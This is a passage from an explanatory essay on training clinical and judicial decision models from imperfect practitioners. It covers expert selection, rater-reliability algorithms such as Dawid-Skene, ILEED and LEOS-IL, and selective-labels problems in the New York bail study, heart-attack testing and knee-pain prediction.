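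Some of the advantage may also come from what the judges did after deciding to release someone. Compared with low-skill judges handling defendants with the same risk scores, high-skill judges were 13 points more likely to order supervision and 9 points more likely to set drug or alcohol conditions, such as treatment. They were 10 points less likely to set money bail. If treatment kept some defendants out of trouble, a model that copied only the choice between release and jail would lose that benefit. A developer could include the conditions in the model because, unlike a judge's hunches, they are in the court's data.

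### How many doctors can beat a simple rule

Researchers can use a hospital's records to calculate an upper limit on how many of its doctors do better than a simple rule, even if the records don't name the doctors. *Trust Me, I'm a Doctor?* (Shahn and Stensrud, 2026) considers a treatment that did better than no treatment in a randomised trial, so the simple rule is to treat everyone. A skilled doctor could beat this rule by spotting the patients whom treatment would harm.

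Outcomes are scored from 0 to 1, with 1 the best. V_T is the average outcome if everyone gets the treatment, V_C the average if nobody does, and V_U the average under doctors' actual decisions. The analysis focuses on cases where V_U falls between V_C and V_T. It rests on two assumptions: doctors' treatment habits are unrelated to the kinds of patients they see, and no doctor gets worse results than treating nobody would.

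Let π be the share of patient visits that are with doctors who do at least as well as the simple rule. Those visits average at least V_T and all the others average at least V_C, so V_U must be at least πV_T + (1 − π)V_C. Rearranging gives:

π ≤ (V_U − V_C) / (V_T − V_C)

If treating everyone raises the average outcome by 0.25 and doctors' actual decisions raise it by 0.05, then at most 0.05 / 0.25 = 20 percent of visits are with doctors who do at least as well as treating everyone. At most 0.05 / 0.30, or about 17 percent, are with doctors who do better than that by at least 0.05.

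The share of patients treated can lower the ceiling further. In this example, usual care falls 0.20 short of treating everyone. Leaving one patient untreated can lose at most one full point on the outcome scale, so doctors must have left at least 20 percent of patients untreated. If they treated 79 percent, they left 21 percent untreated, and only the extra 1 percent could reflect wise decisions to withhold treatment. Shahn and Stensrud's formula then puts the ceiling for doctors who beat the rule by 0.05 at 10 percent.

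A larger share of visits could be with doctors who match or beat the rule when the treatment makes less difference. If treating everyone raises the average by 0.05 and usual care raises it by 0.03, that share could be as high as 60 percent. But if doctors treat 97 percent of patients, at most 25 percent of visits could be with doctors who beat the rule by 0.02.

The true share could be anywhere below these ceilings, including zero. The ceilings also depend on the assumptions. If some doctors do worse than treating nobody, others must be doing better to produce the same average, so there could be more good doctors than the formula allows. The bail court shows that experienced professionals can do worse than chance. The assumption about patients could also fail, for example if academic hospitals treat more aggressively and also attract more of the patients who benefit.

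In other cases, usual care (following the doctor's advice) does better on average than either treating everyone or treating nobody. Shahn and Stensrud cite a textbook example involving lung cancer. In such a case, a model of ordinary practice might be worth having even if nobody can say which doctors are best.

If the records identify doctors, researchers can learn something about how widely doctors' results vary from as few as two patients per doctor, and each additional patient narrows the possible range for the share of doctors who beat the rule. With enough patients per doctor, and enough information to adjust for differences between those patients, researchers could measure each doctor's performance directly.

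Shahn and Stensrud also calculate how sure a patient should be of a doctor's skill before following the doctor's advice instead of the trial. Suppose there are only two types of doctor, and the good ones beat the rule by 0.05. In the example with the 17 percent ceiling, if as many doctors as possible are good, the rest do no better than treating nobody, which is 0.25 worse than the rule. Trusting a doctor gains 0.05 if the doctor is good and loses 0.25 otherwise, so it is better than following the rule only if the patient is more than 0.25 / 0.30, or 83 percent, sure that the doctor is good. A developer choosing a doctor to copy would need to be just as sure, and a place in the apparent top tenth after 100 patients would give far less confidence than that.

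## Training on selected or more skilled practitioners

A developer who cannot be sure how skilled any one doctor is could still train a model on a group of doctors whose patients have done well. Some would be in the group because of luck or easier patients, but the group as a whole would probably be more skilled than average. In 2018, Jason Ku Wang, Jonathan Chen and their colleagues at Stanford tested whether training on such a group produces better advice than training on all doctors.

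### Low-mortality clinicians against the crowd

The Stanford team was developing software that suggests tests and medications for hospital patients. *How should an algorithm generate recommendations for patient care?*, on Stanford's Scope blog, compares the software to Amazon's recommendation feature because the software shows doctors what their colleagues ordered for similar patients.

The team used records from 2010 to 2013 covering 1,822 clinicians at an academic hospital. They compared the number of each clinician's patients who died within 30 days with the number expected. Using a P-value, which measures how surprising a gap would be if it were due to chance alone, they classed 397 clinicians as low-mortality and 110 as high-mortality. Chen told Stanford's Scope blog that the other measures they tried ranked clinicians in much the same way. A clinician with few patients can rarely get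 a small P-value, even with very good results, so this method probably favoured busy clinicians as well as skilled ones.

The researchers matched patients on recorded characteristics, then trained one model on each group's patients and another on all clinicians' patients. Each model produced ranked lists of orders for six common reasons for admission, such as pneumonia and chest pain. The researchers compared these lists with clinical guidelines and with doctors' orders for patients who did better than expected. Here the AUC is the chance that a model ranks an order on the reference list above one that is not on it.

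| Source of the list | Patients | AUC against guidelines | Average AUC against cases with good outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| All clinicians | 5,230 | 0.86 to 0.91 | 0.91 |
| Low-mortality clinicians | 1,046 | 0.79 to 0.84 | 0.87 |
| Order sets that hospital staff wrote by hand | – | 0.65 to 0.77 | 0.78 |

The model trained on everyone did better on both tests. Chen attributes this to the unusual habits of individual doctors averaging out. The researchers describe the choice between training on experts and training on everyone as a trade-off between bias and variance. Experts' decisions may be closer to the ideal, but training only on experts means using fewer patients, which makes the model more likely to pick up chance patterns in the sample.

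To see how this works, suppose that doctors should ideally give a drug to 50 percent of a certain type of patient. The best doctors give it to 48 percent, and all doctors together give it to 46 percent. A developer estimates these percentages from a sample of patients, and the average squared error is:

average squared error = bias² + variance

With 100 patients of the best doctors, the bias is 2 percentage points and random variation has a standard deviation of 5 points. With 500 patients drawn from all doctors, the bias rises to 4 points, but the standard deviation falls to 2.2 points.

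| | Best doctors | All doctors |
|---|---|---|
| Share of patients who get the drug | 48% | 46% |
| Typical error with 100 and 500 patients | 5.4 points | 4.6 points |
| Typical error with 1,000 and 5,000 patients | 2.5 points | 4.1 points |

The model trained on the crowd does better than the model trained on the best doctors when data are scarce and worse when data are plentiful, although the best doctors are equally good in both rows. The Stanford comparison had the same five-to-one ratio, so it changed both who made the decisions and how many decisions the model learned from. Training the crowd model on only 1,046 patients would have separated these two effects. The result is a good reason not to discard four fifths of a dataset of this size, but it does not show that the low-mortality clinicians' decisions were no better than anyone else's.

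Selecting practitioners also helps little when they all practice in much the same way. *Inpatient Clinical Order Patterns Machine-Learned From Teaching Versus Attending-Only Medical Services* (2018) compared orders from hospital teams that include trainees with orders from teams of fully trained doctors. The teams' practices varied somewhat, but the top suggestions learned from their orders were similar.

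If all the clinicians at a hospital make the same mistake, it will appear in both the experts' list and the crowd's. Comparing the lists with guidelines could expose some of these mistakes. Comparing them with cases that turned out well is a weaker check, because clinicians at the same hospital treated those patients too. With either comparison, the researchers would have to score women and men separately to find that doctors order fewer tests for women with chest pain.

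### Panels of experts

A developer can ask experts to label cases afresh instead of searching old records for good decisions. In *Grader variability and the importance of reference standards* (2017), Krause, Gulshan and colleagues did this for diabetic retinopathy, retinal damage that can cause vision loss. Three retina specialists independently graded 1,813 usable photographs on a five-point scale, then discussed any they disagreed on until they reached consensus.

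Judged by that consensus, the specialists had individually caught only 74, 75 and 82 percent of the moderate or worse cases. A majority vote would have caught 88 percent. It would have missed 25 of the 210 photographs showing such cases, and recorded 22 of those 25 as showing no disease.

The specialists could have missed these cases without sharing a blind spot. Even if each had missed cases independently at the rates above, a majority vote would have caught only 87 percent. Discussion helps because a specialist who has spotted a tiny bulge in a blood vessel can point it out to two colleagues who missed it, instead of being outvoted. But the specialists did not discuss photographs they had all agreed on, so any mistake all three made is still in the consensus.

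Extra training made less difference than one might expect. Three general ophthalmologists each caught 75 or 76 percent of the moderate or worse cases, about the same as two of the three specialists, even though the specialists had set the standard, which should have favoured them. The specialists had a clearer advantage as a group, since the ophthalmologists' majority vote caught only 84 percent.

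Because consensus grading takes so much time, Krause and colleagues obtained it for only 3,737 of the photographs they used to develop their software. They trained the model on about 1.7 million photographs with ordinary grades, then used the consensus grades to choose between versions of it. Good grades matter for this choice. Sharper images improved the detection of mild disease by only about 1 percent when measured against the specialists' majority vote, but raised the AUC from 0.952 to 0.984 when measured against the consensus.

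The finished model caught 97 percent of moderate or worse cases but raised more false alarms than the specialists. The researchers had also enlarged the training set and adopted a newer network design, so we cannot tell how much of the improvement came from the consensus grades. Still, a developer with access to a few excellent practitioners could use their decisions in the same way. There might be too few to train a model but enough to judge which model is best.

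Experts disagree more when the question is less clear-cut. In *The impact of inconsistent human annotations on AI driven clinical decision making*, Sylolypavan, Sleeman and colleagues (2023) used 60 sets of patient readings that 11 intensive-care consultants in Glasgow had each rated from A (fairly stable) to E (severe cardiovascular instability). The researchers trained a separate model on each consultant's ratings and applied all 11 models to patients from another database. The models' average agreement was 0.26, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

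The researchers then selected consultants by "learnability", meaning how well a model could reproduce a consultant's own ratings. They tested the resulting models on 2,600 sets of readings, half from patients about to leave intensive care alive and half from patients about to die. A model was correct if it gave an A rating to readings from the survivors and an E rating to readings from the patients about to die. Training on the majority vote of all 11 consultants gave 25 percent accuracy, while training on the majority vote of the most learnable ones gave 44 percent.

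Selection clearly helped on this test, but rating every patient A would have scored 50 percent. The models did badly partly because they could also answer B, C or D, which always counted as wrong. The researchers suspect that the consultants avoided the ends of the scale. When the researchers combined predictions from five successive hours and used less extreme cutoffs, the model trained on selected consultants was only slightly better.

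Learnability measures how consistent a consultant's ratings are, not whether they are right. A consultant who rated every patient C would be perfectly learnable, and so would one who consistently underrated the same group. Across the 11 consultants, learnability correlated with accuracy at 0.51 on the first test and −0.51 on the test with less extreme cutoffs. Sylolypavan and colleagues take such results as evidence that there may be no "super expert" whose judgement should settle disagreements. This evidence is indirect because the data were anonymous and the researchers did not know which consultants were the most senior.

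### Working out skill from disagreement

Dropping the weaker experts also discards their correct labels. An alternative is to keep everyone's labels and use an algorithm to estimate how reliable each expert is. The statisticians A. P. Dawid and A. M. Skene published the classic method in 1979. It applies when several people have labelled the same cases and nobody knows the true answers.

The algorithm can start by treating the majority answer as correct and measuring how often each rater agrees with it. It then recalculates the probability of each answer, giving more weight to the raters who seem more accurate. It uses these probabilities to re-estimate each rater's accuracy, and repeats the two steps until the estimates barely change. The full version estimates a separate rate for each kind of error, so it can also distinguish strict raters from lenient ones.

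Suppose raters A, B and C answer many yes-or-no questions, half of which have the answer yes. They are right 90, 80 and 60 percent of the time, and their errors are independent. The majority is right 87.6 percent of the time. A agrees with the majority in 88 percent of cases, B in 86 percent and C in 70 percent. As first estimates of accuracy, these rates are too high for B and C, because their own answers helped decide the majority. With enough cases, further rounds of estimation bring the estimates to the true values of 90, 80 and 60 percent.

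A's opinion now outweighs the other two combined. If A says yes while B and C say no, the odds that the answer is yes are:

(0.9 / 0.1) ÷ [(0.8 / 0.2) × (0.6 / 0.4)] = 9 / 6 = 1.5

This means a probability of 60 percent, so the algorithm chooses yes. Its answers are right 90 percent of the time.

It may seem odd that anyone could calculate skill without knowing a single correct answer. The information comes from how often each pair of raters agrees. A and B agree in 74 percent of cases, A and C in 58 percent, and B and C in 56 percent. If p is A's accuracy, then:

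(2p − 1)² = (2 × 0.74 − 1) × (2 × 0.58 − 1) / (2 × 0.56 − 1) = 0.64

This gives p = 0.9, but p = 0.1 also fits, because raters who were each wrong 90% of the time would agree just as often. To rule out p = 0.1, a developer has to assume that the raters are generally better than chance.

The method also assumes that the raters do not make the same mistakes. Suppose instead that B and C are both right 80 percent of the time but always give the same answer, perhaps because they trained together. A is still right 90 percent of the time, and A's errors are independent of theirs.

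| | True accuracy | Estimated accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Rater A | 90% | 74% |
| Rater B | 80% | 100% |
| Rater C | 80% | 100% |

The algorithm now rates the two weaker raters as never wrong and uses their answer whenever A disagrees. Adding more cases would not fix this. A prejudice that most raters share could have the same effect, because the algorithm would count their agreement as skill and give lower scores to raters without the prejudice.

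### Skill that varies from case to case

Hospital and court records usually contain only one decision per case, so agreement between raters can't be measured. Beliaev, Shih and colleagues (2022) developed a method for this situation, ILEED, in *Imitation Learning by Estimating Expertise of Demonstrators*. It requires records of who made each decision, but no information about how skilled each decision-maker is.

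ILEED describes each case by the skills it calls for, written as a list of numbers f(x), and each practitioner i by a matching list of strengths, ωᵢ. It multiplies the two lists item by item, adds up the results and squeezes the total into a number between 0 and 1. That number, ρ, is the practitioner's expertise in that case. If π* is the best policy and there are n possible decisions, the practitioner's own policy is:

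πᵢ(a|x) = ρ × π*(a|x) + (1 − ρ) / n

ILEED assumes that a practitioner follows the best policy with probability ρ and otherwise picks at random. Suppose a doctor has a ρ of 0.88 for heart cases and 0.27 for lung cases, and each case has four possible treatments, one of them best. The doctor will choose the best treatment for 91 percent of heart patients and 45 percent of lung patients. Training searches for the combination of best policy, skills and strengths that makes the recorded decisions most likely. Setting every ρ to 1 would make ILEED the same as ordinary imitation learning.

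Beliaev and colleagues tested ILEED on simulated grid worlds and on human demonstrations of robot control and chess endgames, but not on decisions about patients or defendants. ILEED outperformed competing methods in 21 of 23 settings, with an average improvement of 7 percent.

ILEED can provably find the best policy under certain conditions. The practitioners' errors must be random guesses, and every practitioner must sometimes handle every type of case. The algorithm must also be given the skills each case requires, and different cases must require overlapping skills.

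Without such conditions, the records can have more than one explanation. Suppose doctors give treatment A to 70 percent of patients with identical records and treatment B to the rest. The doctors might be experts who know that both treatments are reasonable. Or treatment A might be right for all these patients, but the doctors recognize this only 40 percent of the time and toss a coin otherwise, which also gives 70 percent (0.4 + 0.6 / 2 = 0.7).

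ILEED can sometimes handle an error that most practitioners share, even though such an error is not a random guess. In the earlier example of one expert among ten practitioners, the expert was right about group B 95 percent of the time and the others 40 percent, so the most common answer was always wrong. ILEED would do better if it could estimate skill with group B separately and all ten practitioners had equal caseloads. The table gives ILEED's average cross-entropy penalty per decision (lower is better).

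| How often the other nine are right | Penalty if the model takes the right treatment as best | Penalty if it takes the wrong treatment as best |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | 0.64 | 0.68 |
| 20% | 0.64 | 0.52 |

In the first row, the nine choose almost at random, so the expert's consistency is enough for the model to learn the right treatment. In the second row, the nine are consistently wrong, and the model learns their mistake. The model switches from the right treatment to the wrong one when the nine are right about a third of the time.

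By the same arithmetic, if nine practitioners were right 60 percent of the time and the tenth was wrong 95 percent of the time, ILEED would copy the tenth.

### Asking an expert which behaviour is good

Real mistakes often follow a pattern. *Imitating the Imperfect* presents a method called LEOS-IL that allows for this. It assumes that there is one good way of behaving and one bad way, and that practitioners differ only in how often they follow each. If αᵢ is the share of practitioner i's decisions that follow the good way, then:

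decisions of practitioner i = αᵢ × good behaviour + (1 − αᵢ) × bad behaviour

The algorithm starts with random values of α and alternates between two steps. First, it trains a network to predict which practitioner made each decision, using a method that also gives each decision a quality score. A decision typical of practitioners with a high α gets a high score. Second, it resets each practitioner's α to the share of their decisions that score above one half. If all practitioners end up with nearly the same α, the algorithm restarts with new random values.

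This method has the same mirror-image problem as Dawid and Skene's. Suppose good doctors always order a certain blood test and bad ones never do. One doctor orders it for 90 percent of patients and another for 20 percent, so their values of α are 0.9 and 0.2. If the test is instead a waste of money, the values are 0.1 and 0.8, but the records are identical. LEOS-IL therefore needs an expert to say whether at least one decision was good. The researchers normally asked about five decisions and swapped all the labels if most of the answers showed they were reversed. Asking about one decision worked about as well.

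The researchers tested LEOS-IL only on simulated robots. They created six demonstrators by mixing the actions of a fully trained program with actions from early in its training. In one test, the share of good actions ranged from 10 to 90 percent across the demonstrators. A four-legged robot trained with LEOS-IL scored 6,085 points, compared with 1,428 for ILEED and 1,342 for simple imitation. A method that learned only from the good actions scored 5,660. LEOS-IL still scored 5,932 when only 5 to 15 percent of each demonstrator's actions were good.

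These scores are impressive, but the demonstrators fitted the method's assumptions exactly, and real practitioners will not. The robots also practised the task after learning from the records, and LEOS-IL used that practice to improve its quality scores. The practice helped most when good actions were rare. Before it, only 43 to 79 percent of the actions LEOS-IL labelled good really were, depending on the robot, and afterwards at least 88 percent were for every robot. The robots were simulated, so their mistakes harmed no one, but a hospital could not let a model experiment on patients in this way.

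LEOS-IL could avoid copying a bias that most practitioners share, as long as some do not. If nine doctors in ten often skip a test that women need and the tenth rarely does, the algorithm might separate the two patterns, and the expert would then identify the good one. But if all ten skip the test equally often, the habit does not distinguish one doctor from another, so the algorithm cannot identify it as bad.

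Two patterns may also be too few. Suppose the doctors who choose the best drug doses are also the ones who skip tests for women. LEOS-IL could put both habits into the same pattern, and an expert who approved the doses would unknowingly approve the skipped tests too.

### Copying the treatment of patients who did well

Islam's doctoral dissertation, *Offline Apprenticeship Learning for Human-Centric Environments* (2026), applied similar ideas to septic shock, a dangerous complication of infection, using health records from the Christiana Care health system, the Mayo Clinic and the MIMIC-III intensive-care database. The records covered 8,512 hospital visits in which the patient developed septic shock and the same number in which the patient did not.

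The dissertation's "expert" demonstrations are the treatment histories of patients who avoided shock, regardless of whether their clinicians were known to be good. A method called HALIDE also uses the less successful histories but gives them less weight. The table shows F1 scores for predicting clinicians' recorded decisions after training a model on each of four versions of the data.

| Training data | Christiana Care | Mayo Clinic | MIMIC-III |
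|---|---|---|---|
| Expert histories, equal weights | 0.70 | 0.64 | 0.85 |
| Expert histories, weighted by quality | 0.72 | 0.68 | 0.85 |
| All histories, equal weights | 0.65 | 0.66 | 0.85 |
| All histories, weighted by quality (HALIDE) | 0.63 | 0.68 | 0.87 |

At Christiana Care, the smallest of the three datasets, the model did best when trained only on the expert histories, but in MIMIC-III, the largest, it did best when trained on all the histories. This is the opposite of what we would expect from the bias-variance trade-off alone, since extra data should help most when data are scarce. Islam suggests that a wider range of histories is more useful where care is more complex and varied. But HALIDE's advantage in MIMIC-III was only about 0.02, while its scores there had a standard deviation of 0.13, so the pattern may not be real.

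Most decisions in a patient's treatment are routine, and a second method, CCHAL, is designed to find the ones that matter. For each decision, it looks up the 15 most similar moments among patients who avoided shock and the 15 most similar among patients who did not. It does this separately for patients who started at high and low risk. For example, the decision gets a high weight if 12 of the first 15 patients received a drug and only 5 of the second 15 did, but a low weight if 12 in each group received it. CCHAL outperformed all seven earlier methods at Christiana Care and the Mayo Clinic, and roughly tied with the best of them on F1 in MIMIC-III.

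All these scores measure how well a model predicts what clinicians did, and nobody has tested whether following the model's advice would prevent septic shock. Islam's only live trial of a related method was in a university probability course. A doctor's record over 100 patients is mostly luck, and one patient's outcome is a much noisier sign of good care. The dissertation acknowledges that its quality rankings may partly reflect clinicians' experience and case mix.

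Another problem is that the definition of septic shock depends partly on treatment. A patient meets it after persistently low blood pressure or after receiving any vasopressor, a drug that raises blood pressure. Suppose two doctors have equally ill patients whose blood pressure is falling but not yet low enough to meet the definition. One gives a vasopressor early, so the treatment counts as a failure. The other waits, and if the patient recovers, the treatment counts as an expert demonstration.

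CCHAL is also unlikely to correct a mistake that clinicians make with nearly everyone. If a hospital gives most of its Black patients antibiotics too late, the similar patients in both comparison groups will mostly have had the same delay. The method will give those decisions little weight but have few examples of prompt treatment to copy.

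## Training on outcomes instead of decisions

A model trained with extra weight on patients who did well still copies what clinicians did. A model trained to predict outcomes instead learns what happened to people after the decision. The main difficulty is that practitioners' decisions also determine which outcomes are recorded.

### Outcomes that nobody can see

When a judge jails a defendant until trial, nobody finds out whether he would have come to court. Developers can therefore train a model only on the defendants whom judges released, although the court needs predictions about all defendants. This is called the selective labels problem. It would be fairly harmless if judges chose at random among defendants with the same file, but they usually don't.

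*Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues, 2018), a study of New York bail decisions, is the best-known attempt to deal with this problem. In their 2017 working paper, Kleinberg and colleagues illustrate the problem with gang tattoos. Judges can see a tattoo in the courtroom, but it isn't in the data. Suppose tattoos are a strong sign that a young defendant will miss court, and judges never release anyone who has one. The numbers might look like this for 1,000 young defendants with identical files.

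| | No tattoo | Tattoo | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defendants | 800 | 200 | 1,000 |
| Defendants whom judges release | 800 | 0 | 800 |
| Defendants who would miss court if released | 80 | 120 | 200 |
| Missed court dates in the records | 80 | 0 | 80 |

A model trained on these records would learn a risk of 10 percent (80 out of 800), when the true risk for the whole group is 20 percent. If the court then released all 1,000 because they looked safe, missed court dates would rise from 80 to 200.

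The true risk for people with a given file is:

risk = share released × risk among the released + share detained × risk among the detained

The records contain every term except the last. Here, the risk is 0.8 × 10 percent plus 0.2 × an unknown rate between 0 and 100 percent, so it could be from 8 to 28 percent. More records from the same judges would not narrow that range. Researchers have proposed statistical corrections, including one in *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018), that add further assumptions.

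However, the outcome is missing only when a model would release someone whom the judge jailed. If the model would jail someone whom the judge released, the records show what that person did. Kleinberg and colleagues designed much of their study around this asymmetry.

### New York's judges against a model

The researchers obtained 758,027 New York City cases from 2008 to 2013 in which a judge decided whether to release the defendant. They set aside 203,338 of these for a final check. In the rest, judges released 73.6 percent of defendants, and 15.2 percent of those released missed court.

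The model was trained to predict missed court dates because New York law required judges to consider only that risk. It used the defendant's current charge, criminal record (including earlier missed court dates) and age, but not race. The method, gradient-boosted decision trees, builds a long series of small flow charts of yes-or-no questions and fits each new one to the errors left by the earlier ones.

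The model had an AUC of 0.71 among released defendants. The researchers point out that this figure does not measure whether the model would improve on the judges. Even a very accurate model could not help judges who already sorted defendants perfectly, but a weak model could help judges who released people at random.

Judges released 48.5 percent of the defendants whom the model placed in the riskiest 1 percent, and 56 percent of those released missed court. So the judges had not picked out a safe subgroup that the model had wrongly rated as risky. But they might have known the risk and released these people anyway because they were reluctant to jail anyone before trial.

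To test this, Kleinberg and colleagues compared lenient judges with stricter ones who worked in the same courthouse on the same weekday in the same month and therefore saw similar defendants. The most lenient fifth of judges released 82.9 percent of defendants, and the next fifth released 6.6 percentage points fewer. If the stricter judges ranked defendants by risk as the model did and just tolerated less risk, all their extra detentions would have come from the riskiest 12 percent of defendants. Only a third did, and in the other two thirds the judges jailed lower-risk people while releasing riskier ones.

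To measure the effect of this mis-ranking, the researchers took everyone the most lenient judges had released, whose outcomes were all on record, and simulated jailing some of them, starting with those at highest predicted risk. They then compared the number of missed court dates with the number under stricter judges. On average, the model needed only 48 percent as many extra detentions as the stricter judges to prevent the same number of missed dates.

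This comparison would overstate the model's performance if lenient judges were especially good at spotting hidden risk, because the people they released would then be unusually reliable. The researchers checked by training a model only on people whom lenient judges had released and applying it to people whom stricter judges had released. If lenient judges had this skill, the model's risk predictions would have been too low, but they were about right.

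### Re-ranking every defendant

A court that used the model for all its decisions would also release some people whom judges now jail. To simulate this, Kleinberg and colleagues had to fill in the missing outcomes by assuming that each jailed defendant would have behaved like released defendants with similar records. This assumption fails in the tattoo example. The table shows the results per 1,000 defendants.

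| | Judges | Model, same number jailed | Model, same number of missed dates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defendants jailed | 264 | 264 | 153 |
| Defendants who miss court | 113 | 85 | 113 |

In the published version, these gains are 24.7 percent less failure to appear, or 41.9 percent less detention. The model did better than each of the 25 judges with the most cases. It still performed well when the researchers trained it on cases up to 2012 and tested it on cases from early 2013. In data on 151,461 felony defendants from 40 large American counties, a similar model could have reduced missed court dates and rearrests by 18.8 percent, or detention by 24.5 percent. The simulation assumes that judges always follow the model, so a real court's gains would also depend on whether its judges' overrides were better or worse than the model's decisions.

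The new policy can be treated as a series of swaps, in which the model jails a risky person whom the judge released and releases a safer person whom the judge jailed. Most of the gain came from jailing the risky people, whose real outcomes are known because the judge released them, so most of it doesn't depend on the filled-in outcomes.

The researchers also tested a worst case. If the most lenient judges release 70 percent of people at some level of predicted risk, the worst case assumes that all of the other 30 percent would have missed court. The working paper reports that the model would still reduce missed court dates by 14.4 percent or detention by 18.5 percent. The underlying rates in the same table imply smaller reductions, of about 7.5 and 11 percent. The model does better than the judges with either set of figures, even though the assumption is much harsher than one would expect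 in a real court.

### Racial limits on the model

Without any constraint, the model would have jailed slightly more Black defendants and slightly fewer Hispanic defendants than the judges did. Kleinberg and colleagues then ranked defendants within each racial group and capped each group's share of the jail population. The total number of people jailed is the same under every rule in the table.

| Rule | Reduction in missed dates | Black share of those jailed | Hispanic share of those jailed |
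|---|---|---|---|
| Judges' decisions | – | 57.3% | 31.6% |
| Model without a constraint | 24.7% | 59.8% | 30.2% |
| Model with the judges' racial shares | 24.6% | 57.3% | 31.6% |
| Model with equal release rates for every race | 23.0% | 48.8% | 33.2% |

Equalizing release rates across races adds very few missed court dates, presumably because many defendants near the cutoff have similar risks, so changing which of them go to jail has little effect on the total. A court could therefore have reduced both missed dates and the racial gap in detention compared with the judges' decisions.

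But someone has to impose the constraint, and the software has to know each defendant's race to apply it. Equal release rates are also a different goal from treating equally risky people alike. The outcome model that Arnold and colleagues tested in New York did not use race, but among equally risky defendants it still favoured white defendants by 8 percentage points.

### A model of the judges and a model of the defendants

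Kleinberg and colleagues also trained a model, which they call the "predicted judge", on the same features to predict the judge's decision instead of the defendant's behaviour. This is ordinary imitation learning from pooled data, so the study allows a direct comparison between copying decisions and learning from outcomes.

They again started with the people whom the most lenient fifth of judges had released. This time they jailed more of them, starting with those whom judges would be most likely to jail given their files. The table shows how much each method reduced missed court dates, compared with the lenient judges' own results, when each jailed the same number of extra people.

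| Group of judges | Extra defendants jailed | Reduction by the judges themselves | Reduction by the model of judges | Reduction by the model of defendants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Second most lenient fifth | 6.6 points | 9.9% | 13.4% | 20.1% |
| Middle fifth | 9.6 points | 13.7% | 18.8% | 26.9% |
| Second strictest fifth | 13.5 points | 20.6% | 25.4% | 34.9% |
| Strictest fifth | 22.3 points | 30.7% | 39.9% | 49.8% |

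The model of judges did better than the judges in every row. The researchers say it got "roughly halfway" to the gain from predicting defendants' behaviour, which is accurate when measured by the detentions needed for a given result. The judges jailed an extra 6.6 percent of defendants to achieve the 9.9 percent reduction in the first row. The same reduction required jailing an extra 4.7 percent under the model of judges and 2.8 percent under the model of defendants. Measured by missed court dates, as in the table, the model of judges achieved between a third and a half of the possible gain.

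Imitation achieved its half by removing noise. Judges know things that the files leave out, and if they used this knowledge well, a model without it should have done worse than they did. It did better, so whatever moved judges away from their usual pattern, such as their mood or the defendant's appearance, misled them on balance. Models of seven individual judges with large caseloads also outperformed the judges' actual decisions, so pooling many judges was not the only reason for the improvement. This matches what Goldberg found with psychologists. The models' advantage is an average, however, and in the mid-Atlantic bail court the best judges did better than the model of their decisions.

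The judges were least consistent with high-risk defendants. They treated low-risk defendants much alike, but among equally high-risk defendants, they usually jailed those with some kinds of files and usually released those with others. A model trained to predict the judges' decisions reproduces that difference.

Imitation missed the other half because judges at every level of strictness mis-ranked defendants in similar ways. The researchers conclude that judges give too little weight to important facts in the file, such as the defendant's prior record. Averaging their decisions leaves this mistake in place, and a model can detect it only from data on who came to court. According to The Jerusalem Post, a later study led by the economist Ashesh Rambachan also found that replacing some judicial decisions with an algorithm's could improve outcomes by removing systematic errors.

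### Whom doctors test for heart attacks

Emergency doctors face a similar problem when a patient arrives with chest pain, nausea or trouble breathing. An electrocardiogram and blood tests are easy to do but often inconclusive. A stress test, or a catheter threaded into the arteries of the heart, gives a better answer but costs much more. Missing a heart attack is serious, since Mullainathan (2021), in *Human and Machine Intelligence in Medicine*, puts the death rate from a recent one at 10 to 20 percent and says that treatment roughly halves deaths and later complications. But according to Obermeyer and Mullainathan, in *Diagnosing Physician Error with Machine Learning*, up to 90 percent of these more expensive tests are wasted because they find nothing.

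In *Diagnosing Physician Error*, Mullainathan and Obermeyer (2022) trained a model to predict a patient's chance of having a heart attack from what the hospital knew at the time, then looked for patients whom doctors had treated differently than its predictions would support. They found that doctors tested many patients whose risk was predictably low and who gained nothing from testing, and failed to test many whose risk was predictably high.

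The first error is easy to confirm, because tested patients have test results. The second is harder to confirm because of selective labels, since nobody knows what a test would have shown in an untested patient. The researchers instead looked at what happened to untested patients afterwards, and found serious heart problems and deaths among those at high risk.

Doctors might still have had good reason to skip the test if a patient was too frail for surgery, because testing would not have helped. The researchers therefore compared patients across emergency-department shifts, since testing rates vary between shifts and patients have little control over which one they arrive in. High-risk patients who arrived during shifts with more testing had better outcomes, which suggests that doctors had wrongly left similar patients untested.

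Suppose a hospital tests 1,000 patients with a 1 percent risk of heart attack and leaves 100 patients with a 20 percent risk untested. It will find 10 heart attacks and miss 20. If it moved 100 tests from the first group to the second, it would find 29 with the same number of tests. If it simply told its doctors to test less, it would save money but might miss more heart attacks. Mullainathan and Obermeyer similarly note that financial incentives could explain why doctors test too many people, but not why they also overlook high-risk patients.

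The doctors consistently relied on too simple a picture of risk and gave too much weight to obvious or typical signs, especially chest pain. A model trained to imitate them would learn the same mistakes from the records of who got tested.

### Pain instead of radiologists' grades

The models in the bail and heart-attack studies were trained to predict an event. *An algorithmic approach to reducing unexplained pain disparities in underserved populations* (Pierson, Cutler and colleagues, 2021) instead used patients' own reports of knee pain as the target. The study was about knee osteoarthritis, which radiologists usually grade from 0 to 4 on a scale from the 1950s. Black patients report more knee pain than white patients whose X-rays have the same grade. Doctors could conclude that the extra pain comes from something outside the knee, such as stress, and that knee surgery would not help.

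Pierson and colleagues trained a neural network to predict, from a knee X-ray alone, how much pain the patient reported in that knee. The data came from a study of more than 4,000 Americans who had knee osteoarthritis or were at risk of it. Training the network on radiologists' grades, the more obvious choice, would have made it reproduce the scores that radiologists give Black and white patients.

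Radiologists' grades accounted for 9 percent of the racial gap in pain, and the network's predictions accounted for 43 percent. If Black patients reported 10 points more pain on average, the gap would be 9.1 points among people with the same radiologist's grade and 5.7 points among people with the same network score. The results were similar for patients with lower incomes and less education.

The researchers conclude that much of the unexplained pain comes from damage that is visible on the X-ray but missing from the standard scale. Training on only the best radiologists' readings would not have exposed this, because they used the same scale. Networks trained on a less diverse group of patients explained less of the gap.

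One weakness is that a network could learn to predict more pain for Black patients as a group without finding anything wrong with their knees, and this too would shrink the unexplained gap. Other researchers have since shown that software can often identify a patient's race from an X-ray, even when doctors can see no sign of it. Surgeons would need to know which visible features drive a high score before relying on it. The study also did not test whether patients with high scores benefit from surgery.

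### Learning treatments from who survived

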